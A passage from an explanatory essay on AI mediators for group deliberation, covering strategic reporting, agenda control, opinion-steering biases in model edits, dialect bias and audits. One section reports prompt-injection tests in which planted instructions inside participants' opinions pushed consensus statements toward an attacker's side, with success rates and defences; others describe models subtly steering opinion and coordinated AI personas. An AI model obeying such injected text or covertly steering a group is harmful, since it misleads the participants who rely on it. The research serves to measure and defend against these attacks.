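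The benefit is small. In another example, telling the managers the exact size reduces the firm's losses by about 3.3% compared with letting them talk without this information. Choosing what to withhold adds only 0.07%. If γ is above about 0.41, the firm would prefer that the managers not reveal their preferences at all, because the managers would adapt to wishes that the firm doesn't share. The managers value this information more than the firm does, so the best policy for the firm can leave them worse off than talking directly.

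When the assistant reveals even a plain fact can affect whether a manager reports honestly. Suppose the project's size lies between 0 and 2, and the assistant reveals only whether it is above or below 1. The average is 1.5 for a large project and 0.5 for a small one. A moderate manager whose region needs more activity wants to increase activity by 0.5 on a large project but reduce it by 0.5 on a small one. If she learns first that the project is small, she does better by lying about what her region needs. If she has to report before learning whether it is large or small, she does better by being honest, because her colleague will react three times as strongly to her report on a large project as on a small one.

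A mediator could use the same idea by asking residents what they need before telling them how much money is available. But Sinchaisri and Wang didn't test their model on people, and they assume that the managers settle on whichever pattern of honest and dishonest reports is best for the firm. Their assistant also passes on reports without drafting a compromise.

### Instructions hidden in opinions

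A participant can also try to influence the language model directly through prompt injection, by submitting a text that contains an instruction. The model may follow the instruction as if it came from the organisers. Gudiño-Rosero tested such injections in the thesis on augmented democracy, using opinions from the Habermas Machine experiments in the UK.

The test used 62 yes-or-no policy questions, each with three to six opinions. Gudiño-Rosero replaced one opinion in each group with a text intended to push the group statement for or against the policy. Seven small models wrote the statements: Llama 3.1 8B, Apertus 8B, Qwen 3.5, Ministral 3 8B, Gemma E4B, GPT-OSS 20B and GPT-4.1 Nano. A classifier labelled each statement as agreeing with the policy, disagreeing with it or ambiguous. The analysis included only cases where the statement matched the majority before the attack, which left about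 35,500 pairs of statements.

| Attack | Original statement | Moved to the attacker's side |
|---|---|---|
| For the policy | Ambiguous | 79% |
| For the policy | Against | 58% |
| Against the policy | Ambiguous | 49% |
| Against the policy | For | 35% |

Ambiguous statements were the easiest to shift in all seven models. *Prompt Injection Vulnerability of Consensus Generating Applications in Digital Democracy* (Gudiño, Contet and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier version of the chapter that used three models and a different measure. It also found that evenly divided groups, which most need a mediator, were especially vulnerable. Gudiño-Rosero thinks that persuasive language matters less than the models' failure to distinguish participants' texts from the organisers' instructions. Attacks favouring the positions of right-wing unionist parties succeeded more often than those favouring left-wing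 pro-independence parties, which may reflect bias in the models.

The measured effect of the hidden instructions is probably too large, because each attack also removed an honest opinion. If two people support a policy and two oppose it, replacing an opponent's text with an instruction leaves two supporters and one opponent. A mediator that ignored the instruction might then still write a statement in favour. To isolate the effect of the instruction, one would have to compare it with an ordinary opinion on the attacker's side.

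### How far the defences helped

Gudiño-Rosero tried three defences with Llama 3.1 8B, adding each to the one before. The first is a separate model that filters out suspicious opinions. The second replaces each remaining opinion with a label for its position and a short list of reasons, so that the model writing the statement never receives the original text. The third trains the writing model to count the positions and apply a majority rule before it writes.

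| Defence | Statements with the wrong position |
|---|---|
| None | 57.9% |
| Filter | 47.7% |
| Filter and summaries | 41.6% |
| Filter, summaries and training | 20.2% |

The filter caught 99.3% of the attacks and deleted no honest opinions, yet the error rate fell by only about ten points, to 47.7%. Since so few attacks got through, most of the remaining errors must have another cause, such as the missing opinion or the model's difficulty in following a majority. The training helped most, but it may mainly have taught the model to count. Giving a model a calculator for counting instead of the training reduced the error rate to 29.6%.

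The full defence also changed the position of about 15% of statements when there was no attack. The filter may do worse outside the experiment, because attackers can study a published filter and write texts that get past it. Gudiño-Rosero tested only attacks written in ordinary language.

### Should a compromise match the majority?

Even without an attack, most statements did not match the majority position. The mismatch rate was 56% for the Habermas Machine and GPT-4.1 Nano, 60% for Apertus and 63% for Llama. Picking one of the three labels at random would give a rate of 67%.

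Under Gudiño-Rosero's rule, a statement should agree with the policy if at least half the opinions agree and fewer than half disagree, and it should disagree in the opposite case. The statement should be ambiguous if opinions are split evenly between agreement and disagreement, or if no position has enough support. If three people support a policy and two oppose it, a statement that compromises between the two sides therefore counts as an error.

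Suppose the housing cooperative is deciding whether the common room should stay open until at least eleven. Ada, Bram and Chloe say yes, and Dan and Eva say no. A proposal to close the room at ten and stop the music at seven goes against the majority's answer, although all five prefer it to the present rule. A mediator that always matched the majority could never propose it.

Some mismatches must be real failures, though. A statement is not a compromise if it sides with two people against three and offers the three nothing, or if it is so vague that the classifier can't tell what it supports. The mismatch rate counts these failures together with good compromises, and only the participants' approval of the statements could separate them.

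The labels are also uncertain. The classifier matched GPT-4o's labels 98% of the time, but that figure is for individual opinions, which are usually more clearly on one side than group statements are. The classifier might label as ambiguous many balanced statements that a person would read as cautious support.

The most effective defence makes the mediator more predictable by training it to side with the majority. This is a serious drawback, and Chooi and colleagues criticise majoritarian voting rules for the same thing. A group that wants a compromise would need a defence that keeps out hidden instructions without fixing in advance whose position the statement must take.

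### Which safeguards are worth having?

Separating opinions from instructions is worthwhile, but it doesn't stop every attack. The model that summarises the opinions still reads the original texts, so an attacker can target that model instead. Summaries can also lose details, such as Eva's remark that the music is what keeps her awake. Summarising doesn't prevent exaggeration either, because a false demand such as Blue's 12% looks like any other opinion.

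Letting participants see and correct their predicted rankings, as Tessler and colleagues suggest, protects honest people whose rankings the model predicted wrongly. It also lets a strategic participant try out several versions of an opinion and keep the one that produces the most useful prediction, so the group should limit the number of corrections. Many people may never check their predicted rankings, and few HABERMOLT users revised what their AI representatives had written.

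A final vote by people protects better against hidden instructions. Gudiño-Rosero's tests used only the first stage of the Habermas Machine procedure, in which participants write opinions, so no participant could reject a manipulated statement. In a real session, participants would rank several statements and could criticise the winner. They should also be able to keep the status quo, because an attack may have affected every draft.

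A majority vote between one draft and the status quo has only two options, so the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply. Members have no reason to vote against the option they prefer, unless they expect a rejection to lead to a better draft. But the vote can't undo an exaggeration that has already shaped the draft. Red would still vote for 7%, because it is much better than a 10% cut.

Finally, each person should be able to submit only one opinion, because the median resists exaggeration but not duplicates. If Blue enters its wish three times, the numbers are 2, 4, 8, 8 and 8, and the median rises from 4% to 8%. Language models make it easy to write the same demand in many different voices. Schroeder and colleagues warn in *How Malicious AI Swarms Can Threaten Democracy* of coordinated AI personas that imitate human social behaviour and adapt their tactics. An open consultation would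 be an easy target for them. Organisers can check identities without showing names to the other participants, so people can still write candidly.

Gudiño-Rosero also suggests writing local statements first and then combining them, much like the virtual tables that Tessler and colleagues propose. With a hundred tables of ten, one hidden instruction can directly affect only one local statement. But someone with a hundred false accounts could still reach most of the tables.

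## Bias and steering by the mediator

A mediator can steer a group by choosing what to propose, even if every participant is honest. Suppose three members of a town council want to spend €2 million, €5 million and €8 million on a library, and they spend nothing if they reject the mediator's proposal. The member who wants €5 million prefers any amount between €0 and €10 million to nothing, and the member who wants €8 million prefers any amount up to €16 million. Any proposal between €0 and €10 million therefore gets a majority, and the mediator can choose which one to make. A mediator biased toward library spending can get €9.9 million approved, which is more than any member wants.

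### The power to choose what people vote on

Romer and Rosenthal analysed this kind of power in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978). In their model, an agenda setter makes a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal, and nobody can make a competing one. The setter knows what the voters want and would like to spend as much as possible. Voters have single-peaked preferences and vote honestly.

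Under these assumptions, a worse status quo gives the setter more power. If the council would otherwise spend €3 million on the library, the member who wants 5 accepts at most 7, so the setter can no longer get 10. If it would otherwise spend 4, the limit is 6. If it would spend 5 anyway, no increase gets a majority.

Voters can therefore be better off if the setter may spend some money without asking them. With 4 million guaranteed, the council spends 6 instead of 10. The members who want 2 and 5 prefer 6, and the third likes 6 and 10 equally. Romer and Rosenthal suggest testing the model in Oregon, where school boards needed voters' approval for budgets above a limit that depended on spending in 1916. A district that had spent little in 1916 had a low limit, which should have helped its board get a large budget approved.

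With several issues and several votes, the setter can steer the outcome much further. In *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, McKelvey (1976) showed that a chain of majority votes can almost always lead from any proposal to any other. For example, Finn wants to leave the town's park and road budgets unchanged, Greta wants €40,000 more for parks, and Hugo wants €40,000 more for roads. The current plan raises both budgets by €10,000. The table gives the straight-line distance from each proposal to each member's ideal, in thousands of euros. Members vote on each new proposal against the one above it.

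| Proposal | Finn | Greta | Hugo | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both budgets up by 10 (current plan) | 14.1 | 31.6 | 31.6 | – |
| Both up by 29 | 41.0 | 31.0 | 31.0 | Greta, Hugo |
| Parks down by 28, roads up by 28 | 39.6 | 73.5 | 30.5 | Finn, Hugo |
| Both down by 27 | 38.2 | 72.2 | 72.2 | Finn, Greta |

After three votes, the council cuts both budgets, although nobody wanted a cut and all three members liked the original plan better.

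Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, list what the setter needs for this. The setter must know everyone's preferences and be free to make as many proposals as necessary, however different they are. The members must vote honestly each time, even when they barely prefer one option. There must also be no proposal that beats or ties with all others, but in two or more dimensions there almost never is one. (The 1976 result assumes straight-line distances. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended it to much more general preferences.)

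A simple rule removes most of this power. If the last vote is always between the surviving proposal and the status quo, the setter can't get anything that a majority likes less than the status quo. Finn, Greta and Hugo would all vote to return to the original plan. The setter still has the power that Romer and Rosenthal describe, because many proposals may beat the status quo. Feld and colleagues also show that moving a group away from the centre of its members' views usually takes more votes than moving it towards the centre, and sometimes takes an impractical number.

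A mediator that repeatedly revises a text and asks each time whether a majority prefers the new version is an agenda setter of this kind. It can do harm without planning to, because a consistent bias in its drafts could push the text in one direction.

### How models change the opinions they edit

In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found such leanings in models that edit people's writing. On 13 contested topics, they had nine models from five families turn arguments into social media posts or improve existing posts, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning.

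To measure the opinion in a text, five programs compared its embedding with the embeddings of texts that were labelled as for or against the position. Tsirtsis and colleagues combined the results into a score from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). If x is the score of the original and y the score of the edited version, the bias is

β = y − x

They averaged this over balanced samples from both sides. Their main analysis leaves out edits that reversed the writer's position, since users would probably not post them.

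All the models had biases, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Google's Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable to every topic in one collection except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so some of the effect may come from a general tendency to make posts sound more positive. The models' stated opinions correlated only moderately with their edits (0.41). They expressed a positive opinion of atheism, for example, but tended to make posts less favourable to it.

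The scores depend on embeddings, which can reflect differences in wording rather than opinion, and no people rated the edited posts. However, Tsirtsis and colleagues checked that the scores moved in the expected direction when they gave the models various ideological viewpoints. For example, a conservative viewpoint weakened or reversed the bias in favour of abortion.

### From one edit to a whole network

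To estimate what happens when many people read each other's edited posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues adapted the Friedkin–Johnsen model, a standard model of social influence. At each step, person i's opinion becomes

xᵢ(t+1) = λᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − λᵢ) Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ f(xⱼ(t))

Here λᵢ is how firmly she holds to her original opinion xᵢ(0), and Wᵢⱼ is how much weight she gives to person j. The function f turns j's opinion into the one that others read after the AI has edited it. In the simplest case,

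f(x) = mx + (1 − m)ν

where ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged. If m is 0.9, each edit moves a text a tenth of the way towards ν.

Suppose that everyone has the same λ and that each person has as much influence on others as others have on her. The average opinion then shifts in the long run by the effect of editing everyone's original opinion once, multiplied by

(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)(1 − m))

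For example, suppose the average opinion is 0.5, ν is 0.8 and m is 0.9. One edit adds 0.03. If λ, which measures how stubborn people are, is 0.3, the network multiplies this effect by about 1.9 and the average rises by 0.057. If λ is 0.1, the factor is 4.7 and the average rises by 0.14. If λ is 0.5 or higher, the factor is below 1 and the network weakens the bias.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also simulated about 80,000 users connected as in a real Twitter network, using the edits they had measured for Gemma. The simulated users influenced each other for 100 rounds. When 60% of them had the AI edit their posts about abortion, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off effect. The one-off effect was small, though, and they did not measure changes in real people's opinions.

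A bias accumulates much less when a group uses a mediator only once or twice. But the virtual tables that Tessler and colleagues propose for a thousand residents would use the same mediator at three levels. If the mediator moved the text a tenth of the remaining distance towards its own neutral point at each level, the final statement would be about 27% of the way there.

### When AI agents join the group

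AI agents can also influence a group as ordinary members. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), groups of 24 played a game for 40 rounds. In each round, the program paired the players at random and showed everyone the same abstract figure, made of simple geometric shapes. Each player described it in a sentence, then saw the partner's sentence and a score for how similar the two were. People earned more money for higher scores, and they knew that some partners might be AI agents. The agents ran on a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters.

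The table gives the average similarity of the players' descriptions in the last round, measured with embeddings.

| AI agents | People | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 24 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 21 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 16 | 0.53 |
| 12 | 12 | 0.59 |
| 18 | 6 | 0.73 |

With three agents, the agents seemed to adapt to the people, and the group agreed slightly more than the all-human group. With eight or more, the people moved towards the agents' way of describing the figure more than the agents moved towards the people's. The agents had an advantage from the start because their first descriptions were much more alike than the people's.

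The group with 18 agents agreed about as strongly as the group with three, but on a different kind of description. The group with three agents used words such as "rabbit" and "sit", while the group with 18 used "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". On a scale from 0 to 1 for comparisons with real things, the descriptions scored 0.80 in the group with three agents and 0.05 in the group with 18. People in the group with 18 agents were less satisfied with the final description, even though they had adopted it.

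Judging by the number of participants, there was only one group for each share of agents, so some of the differences may come from the particular people in each group. The thresholds also depend on the model. When eight agents used a smaller Qwen model, similarity was 0.73 instead of 0.53. Describing a figure also requires people only to coordinate, not to give up an interest. The experiment is most relevant to systems such as HABERMOLT, in which AI representatives write many of the opinions.

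### Where the bias comes from

The most direct evidence of bias is for political leaning, and it comes from the edits that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured. Part of this leaning can come from the organiser's instructions. In a second study, they gave Grok 78 posts about abortion, half of them pro-choice and half pro-life, and used the prompt that X had published for its "Explain this post" feature. For pro-choice posts, 35% of Grok's claims supported the post and 10% opposed it. For pro-life posts, most claims supported the post and 4% opposed it. The researchers then removed the prompt's guidelines one at a time. Without the one that asked for "challenging mainstream narratives", the difference was no longer statistically significant. One sentence in a mediator's prompt could bias its drafts in the same way, and participants would not see that sentence.

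A mediator can also misread people who write non-standard English. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on pairs of answers where the better one was already known. When a program translated the texts into African American Language, the models picked the better answer 4 percentage points less often on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

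Such an error reduces a person's influence in a simulated election. If a reward model correctly predicts a share p of a person's choices between two drafts, it votes for the draft she prefers with probability p and for the other with probability 1 − p. Her average net vote for her preferred draft is therefore 2p − 1. This is 0.60 at 80% accuracy and 0.52 at 76%, so a 4-point drop in accuracy cuts her influence by about an eighth.

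Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found that newer models, including GPT-5.5, still reasoned less well about problems written in African American English than about the same problems in standard English. In one comparison, the dialect lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while random typing errors and translation into other languages lowered it by at most 1.2. The reward models in the study preferred standard English only on some types of task, so a fixed correction wouldn't work.

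*Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) reports much larger drops, of 7 to 20 points on one test for Singaporean and African American English. It counted only questions the models had answered correctly in standard English, so accuracy could not rise, and any rewording might have lowered it somewhat. These studies all measured answers to test questions or the scoring of chatbot replies. None tested a mediator, so the size of the effect on group statements is unknown.

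Models also tend to favour dominant positions, as the PoliCon drafts did with the largest party. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 models by having them summarise 1,000 Americans' opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI changes life. Participants said whether they thought their view differed from most people's, and a judge model scored from 0 to 1 how well the summaries represented each opinion. Every model's summaries scored lower for people who thought they were in a minority, by up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on AI. When the researchers split the participants at random, the difference was at most 0.002.

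The summaries did represent people who said they held minority views less well, but this isn't necessarily unfair, because a summary that gives each view space in proportion to its supporters will say less about a rare one. Some of these people also didn't hold a minority view. One participant, for example, was unsure about tariffs, as many others were. When the researchers used embeddings to find unusual opinions instead, they identified mostly different people, but the summaries represented them less well too (by 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI). The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave minorities slightly more weight than their share of the group, so favouring the majority isn't inevitable.

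The evidence that models themselves prefer vague text is weaker. The agents in the description game used more abstract words, but abstract descriptions can be precise, as in "a square above two triangles". Vagueness more likely comes from selecting texts for broad agreement, a cause that Konya and colleagues acknowledge. A better model won't help with that unless the selection rule also changes.

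### What would a neutral mediator do?

*A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) argues against requiring that a mediator never change anyone's mind, because people sometimes should change their minds. A model trained to have no effect on how people intend to vote might learn to hide good arguments or even lie to keep their views as they were. Requiring accuracy isn't enough either, since a text can mislead people using only true facts.

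Another approach is to judge the mediator's procedure. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) recommends aiming for equal voice, mutual respect and reasoned justification, and warns that these values may conflict with users' wish for validation. A mediator could uphold all three and still favor one side in its drafts, so a group also needs a standard for judging the drafts themselves.

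Stray proposes that answers on controversial topics aim for *maximum equal approval*. The same percentage of people on each side should say that the answer fairly includes their perspective, and that percentage should be as high as possible. To apply this, one surveys people on every side and picks the answer with the highest equal approval.

Suppose 90 members of a group are on one side and 10 on the other, and a mediator has three drafts.

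| Draft | Approval among the 90 | Approval among the 10 | Total approving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 20% | 83 |
| B | 60% | 60% | 60 |
| C | 80% | 70% | 79 |

If Stray's rule requires exactly equal approval percentages on both sides, B wins, even though C has more approval on each side. The rule can also mean that the draft with the highest approval from its less satisfied side should win. This is the better version of the standard because it picks C, which at least 70% of each side approve.

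The difference in group size matters more if C isn't available. B then beats A under both versions, although A has 23 more supporters. Moving from A to B gains four supporters in the small group and loses 27 in the large one, but each person in the small group changes that group's approval by 10 percentage points, as much as nine people in the large group change theirs.

Maximum equal approval is reasonable for a description of the debate, because the 90 people in the majority lose little when the text also explains the other view fairly. It is much harder to defend for a rule that binds everyone, since a tenth of the group would count as much as the other nine tenths. The proportional veto core also protects small groups, but gives them blocking power in proportion to their size. Maximum equal approval also depends on who defines the sides. If two of the 90 count as a third side, they get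 as much weight as the remaining 88.

Stray designed the standard for answers to questions, so it doesn't test whether people would accept a compromise. The housing cooperative's music clause, for example, doesn't describe anyone's perspective, yet all five members would accept it. A mediator could apply Stray's standard to its explanation of the dispute and separately ask the members whether they accept the clause.

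### Human mediators, rival drafts and audits

Human mediators can also steer groups. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) concludes that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision. Outside raters found the Habermas Machine's statements more impartial than the human mediators', but they could judge only how impartial the texts seemed, and readers could easily miss a slight bias.

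The comparison also changes when one model serves many groups. Suppose 1,000 human mediators each lean by about 10 points in random directions. Their average lean across all the groups will be only about 0.3 points. A model that leans by 3 points is fairer than a typical human mediator in any single group, but if it always leans in the same direction, its average lean across the 1,000 groups is still 3 points.

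Rival drafts are a more promising answer, because the setter's power in Romer and Rosenthal's model depends on having no competition. If one mediator proposes €9 million for the library and another proposes €4 million, the members who want €2 million and €5 million vote for the €4 million draft. With enough competition, the result should be near €5 million, the middle member's ideal.

The rivals need to have different biases, though. If three models propose 7, 8 and 9, 7 wins, which is still above what the middle member wants. Tsirtsis and colleagues found that models from different families had largely similar biases, perhaps because they learned from much of the same internet text. Models from three companies may therefore offer less choice than they seem to, and 16 drafts from one model probably offer even less. Members who disagree could write the rival drafts themselves. The case for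 competition is theoretical so far, since none of the mediator experiments described here measured whether rival drafters reduce a bias.

Researchers have tested audits in practice. The study of tariff opinions compared scores by subgroup and used a random split to check that the gap between subgroups wasn't due to chance. The Grok study also identified the instruction that caused the bias. To check for dialect bias, an organiser could run the same group's opinions through the mediator twice, the second time with one member's text rewritten in standard English. If the second draft is closer to her view, the mediator probably misread the original. The organiser would need to repeat this many times, because a model's drafts also vary by chance.

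An audit's accuracy depends on its measurements. The judge model in the tariff study was trained on people's ratings, but its scores had a correlation of only about 0.48 with ratings outside its training data. Although it did better than the general-purpose models the researchers tried, asking members of each subgroup to rate the drafts would be safer.

Outsiders also need access to a mediator's instructions. Tsirtsis and colleagues could trace Grok's bias to one guideline because X had published the prompt. They doubt that EU law requires companies to prevent or disclose such biases, so a group that wants to check its mediator may have to make publishing the prompt a condition of use.
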